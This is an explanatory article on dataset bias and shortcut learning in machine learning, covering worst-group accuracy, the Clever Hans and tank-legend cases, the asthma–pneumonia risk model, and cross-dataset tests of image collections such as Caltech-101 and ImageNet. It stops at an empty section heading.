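# Dataset bias in machine learning: its history, its remedies, and why no standard diagnosis exists

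## What dataset bias is and why an ordinary test does not show it

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between a dataset and the task, or the part of the world, that it is meant to represent. In machine learning, programs learn from examples, so a program can rely on this difference and give correct answers for reasons unrelated to the task. It looks competent as long as the examples it is given have the same bias. Researchers have found dataset bias in photograph collections, language tests, chest X-rays and tests that combine pictures with text.

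### How a model gets its score

A dataset is a collection of examples. In the simplest case, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label that gives the right answer, such as "cow" or "camel". A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, often millions of them, that turns an input into a guess at the label. Training adjusts those numbers until the guesses match the labels. Nobody writes down what a cow is. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) observes that the examples themselves define the task. Any slant in the examples therefore also slants the definition of the task.

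A model can memorise its training examples, so its score on them proves little. Practitioners therefore use a held-out test, in which they set some examples aside before training, usually at random, and score the finished model on those. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* explain that if the test examples come from the same distribution as future cases, the test error will on average equal the error in future use. The notes add that assuming the distributions match is a big assumption and usually wrong.

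A benchmark is a shared dataset with a scoring rule, and usually a fixed split into training and test examples, that laboratories use to compare their models. Benchmarks have become the dominant way of evaluating models, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), and the case for a new method largely depends on beating the best earlier score on the test examples.

### Cows and camels

Suppose someone wants a program that tells cows from camels and collects 1,000 photographs, 500 of each animal. In the collection 95% of each kind stand on their usual ground: 475 cows on grass and 25 on sand, 475 camels on sand and 25 on grass. (The two animals are a stock illustration in the field; the numbers here are invented.)

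One model uses only the background, labelling any animal on grass a cow and any animal on sand a camel. Another uses only the animal's shape and is right 90% of the time on any background. In a random held-out set of 200 photographs, about 190 will show an animal on its usual ground, so the background model will score about 95% and the shape model about 90%. The benchmark therefore ranks the background model higher, even though it makes no use of the animal.

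| Test photographs | Background rule | Shape model |
|---|---|---|
| Random held-out sample, 95% on usual ground | 95% | 90% |
| Balanced sample, 50% on usual ground | 50% | 90% |
| Only animals off their usual ground | 0% | 90% |

The accuracy of the background rule equals the share of animals on their usual ground, so the rule leads only while that share stays above 90%. A dry summer that turned the pastures brown could bring the share below that level.

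A random split cannot reveal this, because it gives the held-out photographs the same 95-to-5 mixture as the training photographs. Ten thousand more pictures from the same source would only make the 95% figure more precise. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which gave the phenomenon its usual name, makes the general point that tests on data from the same distribution cannot distinguish the intended rule from an unintended one that also succeeds there. The textbook chapter *Datasets* goes further and denies that benchmark accuracies hold at all beyond the particular dataset.

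The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* reports that image models that rank higher on one well-known dataset generally rank higher on others too, even though their accuracies change. This presumably holds when the competing models rely on the same cues to a similar degree. In the cow benchmark, one model relies entirely on the ground and the other does not use it at all, and the ranking reverses.

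Splitting the photographs into groups brings the failure to light. A group consists of the examples that share both a label and a value of the suspect feature, so there are four here, two of 475 photographs and two of 25. The background rule gets 100% in each large group and 0% in each small one. Average accuracy weights the groups by size:

0.475 × 100% + 0.475 × 100% + 0.025 × 0% + 0.025 × 0% = 95%

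Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst. It is 0% for the background rule and 90% for the shape model. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) describes it as the standard measure of whether models use spurious correlations, and treats a large drop from average to worst-group accuracy as strong evidence that they do.

A group's accuracy is hard to measure precisely when the group is small. A random sample of 200 photographs contains about five cows on sand, so a single lucky guess changes that group's accuracy by 20 percentage points. Someone must also have suspected the ground and marked it on every photograph, so this measure cannot reveal a bias that nobody has thought of. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) works with one suspect feature at a time, marked as present or absent, while acknowledging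 that several can operate at once.

### The vocabulary, and how loosely people use it

The intended feature is the input property that the task's designers want a model to use, here the animal's shape. A spurious correlation is a statistical link between some other feature and the label that holds in the dataset but not in general. A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the benchmark without using the intended feature and fails when conditions change. A model can be trained on a dataset that contains a spurious correlation without learning a shortcut based on it.

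A confound is a third factor tied to both the input and the label. For cows and camels, climate is a confound, since dry regions have more sand and more camels. For X-rays it can be the hospital, because hospitals differ in their equipment and in how many of their patients are ill. An artifact is a trace, left by how people collected or wrote the data, that reveals the label. If every camel picture came from one agency that prints its name in the corner, the name would be an artifact. Each picture would still be a good picture of a camel, so checking examples one by one would not catch the problem. As Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) point out in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, artifacts show only in the aggregate.

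*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) classifies correlations like the agency's name as sampling-induced and correlations like the sand as world-induced. Better sampling removes the correlation with the agency's name but not the one with sand, because a representative sample of the world's camels would still show most of them in dry places. A dataset can therefore represent the world accurately and still be biased for the task.

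In statistics, "spurious" means non-causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found very few machine-learning papers that rely on a causal definition; in practice, the word refers to a correlation that the developer did not intend the model to learn. A non-causal correlation can be dependable. In Bell and Wang's example, the tide and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so either helps to predict the other. Which features count as spurious can also change with the developer's intent. Someone who wants to sort photographs by habitat would want the model to use the sand and ignore the camel.

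Formal definitions have not ended the confusion. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, require a spurious attribute to be "non-predictive" of the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* objects that this excludes correlations that hold without exception in the data, which models are surely the most likely to learn. The same survey recommends reserving "confounder" for the causal third factor. Sixteen months later, the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* still used "confounder label" for the presence of a watermark.

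### Social bias, statistical bias and leakage

Social bias in data is the unfair or stereotyped treatment of people. Liu and He distinguish it from dataset bias using the example of a collection of indoor furniture, which is mostly free of social bias but extremely unrepresentative of the world. The two overlap when the suspect feature is a social one. If a set of portraits contains few blond men, a model may use a person's apparent sex to guess hair colour, and will then misclassify blond men in particular.

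Statisticians call an estimate biased when its average over many samples differs from the true value. The background rule's held-out score of 95% is an unbiased estimate of its accuracy on photographs from that source. But accuracy on that source is the wrong quantity to estimate, and refining the calculation will not correct that.

Leakage, in its narrow sense, means that a model has information in training that it would not have in use. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite a model for predicting high blood pressure whose inputs included whether the patient took drugs for it. The grass in the cow photographs is not leakage in this sense, since every future photograph will have a background too. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer a broader definition, which includes any spurious relationship that arises from the collection,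 sampling or processing of data, and by that definition much dataset bias is leakage. The narrow definition is useful because the two problems need different remedies. Removing the drug input fixes the blood-pressure model, but a clean split between training and test data leaves the grass in the cow photographs.

### Why ordinary training takes the easy feature

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation. It looks for the model $f$ with the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples,

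$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big),$$

where $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its label and $\ell$ a penalty for a bad guess. Nothing in the formula refers to animals, backgrounds or groups. Each of the 1,000 photographs counts for a thousandth of the total, and the two small groups together count for 5%.

With the numbers above, a training procedure that learns the shortcut of judging by the ground alone is correctly minimising average error. Grass favours "cow" by 19 to 1, and a verdict of "camel" from the shape favours "camel" by 9 to 1. If errors in reading the shape are unrelated to the ground, the odds are 19 to 9 that a camel-shaped animal on grass is a cow. The rule with the fewest errors on such photographs therefore always follows the ground, whatever the shape.

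In the harder case, a model neglects the intended feature even though that feature predicts the label better. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a model can extract it from the input. They generated data in which one feature indicated the label 90% of the time and another, with a signal 64 times as strong, did so 85% of the time. Neural networks relied on the stronger signal more than the statistically best classifier would, and deeper networks did so more. Purely linear models showed relatively little of this tendency. In a version with pictures, where the colours of a circle and a square indicated the label, a standard image network relied more on the larger shape's colour even when it was less predictive. Backgrounds usually fill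 more of a photograph than animals do, which may be why models so often rely on them.

The amount of data also matters. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models a learner as minimising the total number of bits needed to describe a rule and to record the labels given the rule's predictions. The rule is described only once, but every example adds bits for its label.

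If the shape model were right 98% of the time, encoding each label would take about 0.14 bits, compared with 0.29 under the background rule. If the shape model also took 1,000 more bits to describe, it would give the shorter total description only beyond about 6,900 photographs, so with 1,000 photographs the background rule would be chosen.

In this theory, more data does not permanently fix the problem, because a learner with enough examples can also learn complicated cues that reveal which source a picture came from, and those cues fail on new sources. Trained networks followed the predicted sequence in Marty and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks. Nobody knows the description lengths for ordinary photographs, so the theory explains the tendency better than it predicts a particular case.

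The exceptions in the training data do less than one might hope to stop a model from relying on the background. A model that has learned the background rule misclassifies only 50 of the 1,000 photographs, and a large network can memorise those 50. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained networks that reached at least 99.9% accuracy on even the worst group of their training examples. On new bird photographs, one of these networks averaged 97.3% accuracy but reached only 60.0% on the worst group.

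### Two tests that can show it

A cross-dataset test trains a model on one dataset and tests it on another that is meant to represent the same task. Torralba and Efros explain in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* that a dataset cannot be compared with the world directly, because the world would have to be represented by another dataset, which could itself be biased. The test therefore uses a second dataset as a substitute for the world. If another team's photographs show only 60% of the animals on their usual ground, the background rule's accuracy falls from 95% to 60%, while the shape model's stays at 90%. The fall shows that the collections differ but not how, since the other team may have used worse cameras or applied the labels differently. A steady score is weak evidence against bias if both teams took their pictures from the same image search, because both collections will then have the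 same grassy backgrounds.

A partial-input test checks whether a model can score above chance when given only part of the input, too little to do the task as intended. Feng and colleagues' procedure is to choose which part to keep, cut every training and test example down to it, train a new model from scratch on the reduced training examples, and test it on the reduced test examples. For the cows and camels, one could cover each animal with a grey box, the same size in every photograph so that its outline doesn't reveal the label. A score of 95%, where guessing gives 50%, would prove that the label can be predicted without the animal, but not that a model trained on whole photographs ignores the animal. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) reports that models for a sentence-comparison task made effective use of the part of the input they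 could have done without. A low score doesn't prove that a dataset is unbiased, either. Feng and colleagues built a dataset in which two code words, one in each half of the input, together gave the label. A model given either half alone could do no better than chance, but a model given both could use the code words to be right every time.

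## Before 2011: early warnings and the repeated replacement of datasets

### Clever Hans

Psychologists encountered this problem before computers existed and worked out much of the logic for detecting it. In the early 1900s Wilhelm von Osten, a German mathematics teacher, exhibited a horse named Hans that appeared to read, do sums and keep track of the calendar, tapping out its answers with a hoof. In 1904 a commission of 13 people, including a circus manager and a veterinarian, correctly concluded that nobody was playing tricks, but that finding did not settle whether the horse could count.

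The psychologist Oskar Pfungst took over the inquiry. *Clever Hans* (1907) describes his series of controls, the first of which varied whether anyone present knew the answer. Hans correctly tapped the number on a card in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner could see it, but in only 8% of 49 tests when nobody except the horse could. For sums, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number to Hans, so that only the horse could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, then 29 of 31 when the two men repeated each test knowing the total. The equivalent for the cow photographs is to test on animals outside their usual surroundings.

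Even with this control, the answers could reach Hans. He named the right weekday for 4 of 14 dates that the questioner had not worked out, but the horse's keeper, who knew the answers, turned out to have been standing there.

Next, Pfungst thought of a number without asking a question, which amounts to a partial-input test, and Hans did just as well. Pfungst then tested Hans with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 tests in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he could not. Pfungst set aside another 11 tests because it was unclear whether Hans could see the questioner. In an earlier trial with smaller blinders, 39 of 108 tests were undecided in this way, and Hans was right in 72% of those. Counting undecided tests as "not seen", as von Osten did, inflates the success rate to about 50% for tests in which Hans supposedly could not see the questioner.

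Hans was responding to the questioner's posture. Questioners bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Stopwatch timings of the head and the hoof supported this only weakly for von Osten, because his movements were so small. The decisive evidence came when Pfungst gave the cue on purpose. He asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind gave similar results.

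One of the regular questioners, a Mr Schillings, had earlier tried to distract Hans with gestures and concluded that the horse ignored visual signs. He had tried the wrong gestures, since Hans reacted only to upward movements of the head, not to sideways ones or to hand movements. Anyone who tests a model for a list of suspect features can likewise miss the feature it uses.

### The tank story

A well-known story about dataset bias in machine learning probably never happened. In the usual telling, the US Army trained a neural network to detect hidden tanks, using photographs of woods with and without them. The network classified the held-out photographs perfectly but did no better than chance on a new batch. It had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, because the photographer had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the others on sunny days.

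*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions of the story, shows that they differ on nearly every detail. In the earliest printed version in the essay, from 1992, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus put the tanks in sunshine and the empty woods under cloud. A 1998 web page reverses the weather. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 2011 that the laboratory had developed two rolls of film differently. In a 2012 textbook, the network detects the angle of the shadows, because the photographer took pictures of the tanks in the morning and the empty range in the afternoon. Other versions set the story in the 1991 Gulf War or replace the empty woods with plywood tanks.

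No version of the story traces back to a report of the experiment. The Dreyfuses called it a "legend", but Hubert Dreyfus did not call it that in his book of the same year. *Detecting Tanks*, an account of a separate search for its origin, rejects a much-reused dataset as the source because the story was already in print by 1992.

The tank story most likely began with a question from an audience. In a 2013 email, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier on a network that detected tanks. He stood up and suggested that the network had only learned to tell a bright picture from a dim one. The email does not say that anyone checked, so the only evidence for the story is Fredkin's memory of raising the doubt. The essay tentatively links the talk to work by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who tried to recognise tanks in aerial photographs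 at the company Philco-Ford in 1962 and 1963. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. A 1962 report from the project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness from the picture, so if that link is right, Fredkin's suspicion was probably wrong.

Other cases are better attested. Minsky also described a friend's machine that distinguished Bach chorales from students' exercises. He noticed that the notes in one corner of the page were enough to tell the two sets apart. This is a late recollection too, but Minsky claimed to have found the flaw himself. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, has admitted to a similar mistake. Student workers photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day, so the classifier used the bubbles to tell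 the classes apart.

The essay argues that the legend also exaggerates the danger, partly because dataset bias tends to limit itself, as a system's mistakes in use produce the counterexamples that will correct it. This is plausible for insect classification but less reassuring in medicine, where those mistakes affect patients.

### Asthma and pneumonia

Pneumonia caught outside hospital affects more than three million people a year in the United States and leads to over a million admissions, according to seminar slides from Brunel University (2018). In the mid-1990s a large American project tried to predict which of these patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, told what happened. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an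 AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of the patient's features. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.)

A less accurate program on the same project produced rules that people could read, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls taking this rule to the project's doctors, who thought the pattern was probably real because they considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. They explained that hospitals tended to send asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and that asthmatics probably noticed trouble with their breathing sooner. In their judgement, the treatment worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other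 patients. Neither account reports measuring how much the treatment contributed.

Sending asthmatics home because a model rated them low risk would have removed the treatment that made their risk low. The correlation between asthma and low risk breaks only when someone acts on the model's predictions. No held-out test could have revealed the problem, because the held-out asthmatics had received the same care. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that a model gets a better test score by learning the pattern. A cross-dataset test would probably have missed the problem too, because other hospitals presumably also treat asthmatics urgently.

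The team chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see the weight on asthma and change it. They inferred, reasonably, that the neural networks had learned the pattern too. They knew of ways to correct a network for asthma, but worried that they could not tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for instance, might also get aggressive care and so appear to be at low risk.

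Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the old datasets two decades later with a model that people could inspect. It covered 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% had died, and 46 features of each. The model has the form

$$g(\mathbb{E}[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j),$$

where $y$ records whether the patient died, $x_j$ is one feature, such as age, and $g$ converts a probability into a scale on which contributions add up. Each $f_j$ is a curve that a doctor can look at, and each $f_{ij}$ is a heat map for a pair of features. The researchers kept only the ten most useful pairs. The model's AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.843 of logistic regression, so on this dataset legibility cost nothing.

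The model had learned that asthma lowers risk. It also assigned lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the rules of the 1990s had not revealed, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. An expert could repair the asthma term by setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raised the risk. The 2015 paper also listed deleting the asthma feature as a possible repair for a neural network, but Caruana later warned that deleting such variables from the data does not solve the problem. The likely reason is that a model trained without the asthma column can recover much of the information from other columns, such as wheezing.

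None of the 46 features recorded the treatment, so the dataset could not show how much care had reduced a patient's risk. But an insurer estimating how many patients will die under existing care would want to keep the asthma pattern.

### A collection of centred objects

The pneumonia team found its problem because a program happened to print a rule that looked absurd. Object recognition researchers could look directly at their pictures, and by 2006 some of them disliked the ones in their standard test, Caltech-101. Li, Andreetto and Ranzato (2022), in *Caltech 101*, describe the dataset as pictures of objects in 101 categories, most with about 50 images, collected in September 2003.

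*Dataset Issues in Object Recognition* (Ponce, Berg and colleagues, 2006) included an average image for each category. Antonio Torralba had made these images by resizing the pictures in a category to the same dimensions and averaging the colours at each point. Many of the categories were still recognisable, because the objects sat in the middle of the frame, in a standard pose, with little behind them. If the objects had varied in position and pose, each average would have been a nearly uniform blur.

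Reported accuracy on Caltech-101 rose from 17% in 2004 to about 60% in 2006. Ponce and colleagues doubted that the increase reflected better models of objects. Comparing small grey versions of the pictures with one another was alone enough to score 16%, and the three best methods of 2006 scored nearly the same, although they represented images quite differently. Researchers had also had years to tune their programs to the public dataset.

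The same paper reports on the 2005 PASCAL challenge, a contest in recognising motorbikes, bicycles, cars and people. The organisers supplied two test sets, one a random split from the same sources as the training pictures and the other from new sources, such as Google image search and local photographs. Programs did worse on the second, as we would now expect in a cross-dataset test.

To find out how much the backgrounds contributed, some of the co-authors separated the features inside each object's outline from those outside it. A program trained and tested on backgrounds alone could often name the category in the first test set, but in the second it was close to chance for bicycles. Yet adding the background to the object did not improve accuracy over the object alone. Accuracy fell sharply when a program trained on the original pictures was tested on pictures with shuffled backgrounds.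 Part of that fall may reflect clutter rather than reliance on the background, since shuffled backgrounds were harder even for a program trained on them. Training on shuffled backgrounds did little harm to accuracy on ordinary pictures, an early hint that varying the training data could help.

*Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?* (Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo, 2008) tested Caltech-101 itself, using a model that should have failed because it had no mechanism for recognising an object that had moved, turned or changed size. The model roughly imitated V1, the first stage of visual processing in the primate cortex. It passed each greyscale image through 96 filters, each responding to stripes of one orientation and width. It then limited and normalised the outputs, compressed them, and fed them to a linear classifier.

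The filter-based system scored 61% with 15 training pictures per category and 67% with 30, where guessing gives less than 1%. It matched or beat five leading systems. The same kind of classifier reached only 16% and 17% on raw pixels, so the filters helped, but they fell well short of recognising objects in general.

Pinto and colleagues then built a test that looked easier, with only two categories, cars and planes, and a few objects in each. They generated the images from three-dimensional computer models so that they could control position, size and angle. As they increased the variation, the same model's accuracy fell towards 50%, which is chance. Increasing the training set from 100 to 1,530 pictures per category raised accuracy by only 2.7 percentage points at one of the harder levels. Caltech-101 had looked difficult because it had many categories, but its photographs left out most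 of the variation that makes recognition difficult. MIT News partly blamed photographers, who tend to centre objects and prefer certain views.

The experiment shows that a program could score well on Caltech-101 without tolerating such changes. Pinto and colleagues ran only their own model on the cars and planes, so the experiment does not show that the five rival systems lacked this ability. It also does not identify which regularities the model used, though the researchers noted that backgrounds in Caltech-101 varied strongly with the category.

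### Each dataset against the last

Griffin, Holub and Perona had already offered a replacement for Caltech-101 in *Caltech256 Image Dataset* (2006), with 30,608 images in 256 categories. They listed the older dataset's faults, including objects that all faced the same way and artifacts from rotating the pictures. They reported that performance halved on the new dataset, and described their collection procedure as similar to the old one. The simple model of Pinto and colleagues scored 24% on Caltech-256 with 15 training pictures per category, which was competitive with early published results.

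Torralba and Efros later described each new image dataset as a reaction to the failings of earlier ones.

| Dataset | What it contained or embraced | What it reacted against |
|---|---|---|
| Lena (1972) | One scanned magazine photograph | Carefully controlled laboratory pictures |
| COIL-100 | 100 household objects on black | Reliance on hand-built models of simple objects such as staplers |
| Corel, 15 Scenes | Professional photographs of complex scenes | Plain backgrounds |
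| Caltech-101 | Objects found through Google | The polish of professional photographs |
| MSRC, LabelMe | Scenes with many objects | A single object in the centre |
| PASCAL VOC | Stricter rules for training and testing | Lax standards in earlier datasets |
| Tiny Images, ImageNet, SUN09 | Very large collections from the internet | Datasets too small for the visual world |

This is an insider's history, since Torralba had helped to build LabelMe, and it makes the motives look simpler than they can have been. Torralba and Efros call Caltech-101 only "partially" a reaction to Corel. They conclude that the field kept rejecting datasets for their biases and then making new ones with much the same biases in another form. The move from Corel to Caltech-101 fits this pattern well. Collecting images from the internet ended the reliance on professional photographers, but people searching for a clear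 picture of an object chose pictures with the object in the middle.

The organisers of PASCAL changed the dataset every year from 2005 to 2007, and from 2008 they withheld the test set and limited how often a team could request a score. These measures slow the gradual tuning of programs to one set of pictures, but they don't correct a bias that the training and test pictures share. Torralba and Efros thought the field lacked a clear understanding of the kinds of bias and where they come from, and in 2011 they began by measuring how much the existing datasets differed from one another.

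## 2011 onward: measuring bias by comparing datasets with one another

Torralba and Efros began with a game called Name That Dataset, in which players saw three pictures from each of 12 well-known image datasets and had to match the pictures to the datasets. Most people in the researchers' laboratories got more than 75% right, even though the game should have been very hard because most of the datasets were meant to sample the same visual world.

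Torralba and Efros also trained a linear classifier to identify which dataset an image came from. They drew 1,000 random images from each dataset and reduced each image to simple measurements, such as the directions of its edges. On new images, the best version was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising at the largest training size they tried.

Some of this was to be expected, since the datasets differed in whether they showed whole scenes or single objects, and in whether the photographs were professional or amateur. To control for subject matter, the researchers repeated the test using only cars, cropped from images in five datasets. The classifier correctly identified the source dataset for 61% of the cars, compared with 20% expected by chance. The cars it classified most confidently were side views from Caltech-101, racing cars from ImageNet,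 cars at unusual angles from PASCAL and cars partly hidden by small objects from LabelMe.

### Training at home and testing away

If a program can name a picture's source, the datasets must differ, but the difference may be harmless. To measure the damage, Torralba and Efros ran cross-dataset tests on six datasets that all had labelled cars and people. In the test of finding images with cars, each program learned from 500 images with a car and 2,000 without, then ranked 50 with and 1,000 without. They scored each ranking by average precision, which is high when the images with cars come at the top. A random ranking would score about 5.

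| Trained on | SUN09 | LabelMe | PASCAL | ImageNet | Caltech-101 | MSRC | Average away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 29.5 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 16.9 | 21.9 | 19.8 |
| LabelMe | 14.7 | 34.0 | 16.7 | 22.9 | 43.6 | 24.5 | 24.5 |
| PASCAL | 10.1 | 25.5 | 35.2 | 43.9 | 44.2 | 39.4 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet | 11.4 | 29.6 | 36.0 | 57.4 | 52.3 | 42.7 | 34.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 7.5 | 31.1 | 19.5 | 33.1 | 96.9 | 42.1 | 26.7 |
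| MSRC | 9.3 | 27.0 | 24.9 | 32.6 | 40.3 | 68.4 | 26.8 |

Each column is a test set, and the diagonal shows the scores of models tested on the same dataset they were trained on. These scores average 53.4, while the scores on other datasets average 27.5. Torralba and Efros remark that a drop this large would take the winner of the PASCAL competition to near the bottom.

A single row is easy to misread because the test sets differ in difficulty. For "person" instead of "car", the program trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 on its own test set and averaged 33.9 on the others. That higher average came entirely from two easy test sets, Caltech-101 (76.7) and MSRC (61.0). On the other three, it scored between 8.9 and 11.8. Programs trained on Caltech-101 and MSRC scored higher than the ImageNet program on those two test sets, with 99.6 and 78.4, so programs still had an advantage on test sets from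 their own datasets.

Comparing programs down a column is safer, because the test set stays the same. The overall averages are also fairly safe, since every test set has equal weight in both the home and away figures. The proportional fall is nearly the same without Caltech-101, whose score of 96.9 might seem to explain most of the gap. The averages are then 44.6 at home and 24.7 away.

### Four kinds of bias

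Torralba and Efros suggested four causes of dataset bias. One is selection bias, which comes from how a dataset's makers find their images, for instance by typing keywords into a search engine. Another is capture bias, which comes from photographers' habits. For example, a Google search for "mug" returned mugs that almost all had the handle on the right. A third is category or label bias, which arises because people draw the boundaries of a category differently, so one annotator writes "painting" where another writes "picture".

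Negative set bias is the least obvious of the four. A program learns what a boat is partly from pictures without boats. If all the boats in a dataset are on water and few of the other pictures show water, the program can find boats by looking for water.

To test for this, Torralba and Efros kept each dataset's own cars but replaced its negative examples, the images without cars, with a sample of the same size from all six datasets. Scores at locating cars fell from 67.6 to 53.8 for SUN09, from 62.4 to 51.3 for LabelMe and from 56.3 to 47.1 for PASCAL. The other datasets evidently contained things that these programs mistook for cars. ImageNet's score rose slightly, which Torralba and Efros attributed to the variety of its negative examples, and Caltech-101's stayed at 97.7, probably because its cars were too easy to find. The researchers could not test whether any of the six had enough negative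 examples, because that would have required an enormous, unbiased collection of labelled images.

### The value of a borrowed picture

A team that is short of data might hope to borrow some from another dataset. Torralba and Efros worked out an exchange rate. Let $AP_i^{\,j}(n)$ be the average precision on dataset $j$ of a program trained on $n$ examples from dataset $i$. The value $\alpha$ of an example from $i$ is the number that satisfies

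$$AP_j^{\,j}(n) = AP_i^{\,j}(n/\alpha).$$

As training data for the PASCAL test, one LabelMe car was worth 0.26 PASCAL cars, so it took almost four LabelMe cars to replace one PASCAL car. Accuracy grows roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data, so improving on the result from PASCAL's 1,250 cars by perhaps 10 points would take about ten times as many PASCAL cars, or about 50,000 LabelMe cars (1,250 × 10 / 0.26).

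Every exchange rate between different datasets was below 1. The highest was 0.91, for SUN09 cars on the LabelMe test, and the rate for Caltech-101 cars on PASCAL was 0. A single rate is only a summary, because it assumes that the two learning curves have the same shape and differ by a horizontal shift.

The algorithms may be partly to blame. Torralba and Efros concede that people learn to see in a narrow environment and still cope with unfamiliar places. But they also argue that no reasonable algorithm will recognise a family saloon from the side if the only cars in its dataset are racing cars seen from behind.

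### Attempts to subtract the bias

If each dataset distorts the same visual world in its own way, a program might learn the distortions separately and discard them. In 2012 Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, tried this, with Torralba and Efros among the co-authors. A linear classifier consists of a list of weights, one for each measurement of the image. Khosla and colleagues gave dataset $i$ the weights $w + \Delta_i$, where $w$ is common to all datasets and $\Delta_i$ belongs to that dataset alone. Training minimised

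$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \lVert\Delta_i\rVert^2 + C_1\sum_i L_i(w) + C_2\sum_i L_i(w+\Delta_i),$$

where $L_i$ is the total penalty for errors on dataset $i$. The $C_1$ term makes the common weights work on every dataset without help, and the $C_2$ term lets each dataset add its own correction. A very large $\lambda$ forces the corrections to zero, which amounts to pouring all the data into one pile.

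Khosla and colleagues trained on three datasets at a time and applied the common weights to a fourth. These weights were better than an ordinary classifier trained on the pooled data at deciding whether an image contained an object in 24 of 25 comparisons, by 2.8% overall. The gain in locating the object was only 0.7%. The corrections appeared to capture real differences between the datasets, because the researchers could use them to identify which dataset a picture came from without having trained them for that task.

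By 2015 researchers had largely replaced hand-designed measurements with the internal outputs of deep networks. In *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, Tommasi and colleagues (2015) repeated the earlier experiments with outputs from a network trained on ImageNet. It became easier to tell which dataset an image came from, and Khosla and colleagues' method now usually did worse than simply pooling the datasets. Tommasi and colleagues suggest that a more detailed description of an image also records more of what is peculiar to its dataset, so the datasets have less in common.

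Deep features removed some biases almost entirely. A program trained on cars in MSRCORID and tested on toy cars in ETH80 had an average precision of 9.7 with older features and over 90 with deep features. For cows, performance still dropped sharply when the program was tested on a different dataset, partly because of negative set bias. When the researchers took the negative test images (those without cows) from the same dataset as the training images, the drop for the program trained on MSRCORID shrank from 78% to 41%.

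Whether deep features reduced dataset bias overall depends on the arithmetic. A program trained to recognise 40 kinds of object in Caltech-256 lost 51.5% of its accuracy on other datasets with the old measurements and 47.9% with deep features, a slight improvement. But its accuracy at home had risen from about 25% to 73%, so the gap in percentage points grew from 13 to 35. Tommasi and colleagues proposed a score that uses the gap in points,

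$$CD = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{home}-\text{away})/100}},$$

and by this measure the bias had got worse, from 0.53 to 0.58. Neither figure is wrong. A user who needs a program for new pictures would presumably ignore both and look at the accuracy away from home, which had roughly tripled.

### Copying a dataset on purpose

Datasets with different makers differ in dozens of ways, but if a second team follows the first team's procedure as closely as it can, the differences should be small. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues repeated the procedure behind ImageNet's test images to create ImageNetV2. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images than on the originals. Liu and He cite ImageNetV2 as evidence that even a replica has its own bias.

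In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues attributed most of the loss to the way the replicators had matched the two sets for difficulty. The replicators had asked several paid annotators whether each picture showed the object named in its label, then chosen new pictures with about the same rate of agreement as the old ones. With so few annotators, the rate for any one picture depends partly on chance. When many of the candidate pictures are unclear, some pass by chance, and the new test is harder than its agreement rates indicate. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. A drop of that size in any cross-dataset test could therefore come from slightly less clear pictures, even if the model relied on no shortcut.

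### The game with web-scale collections

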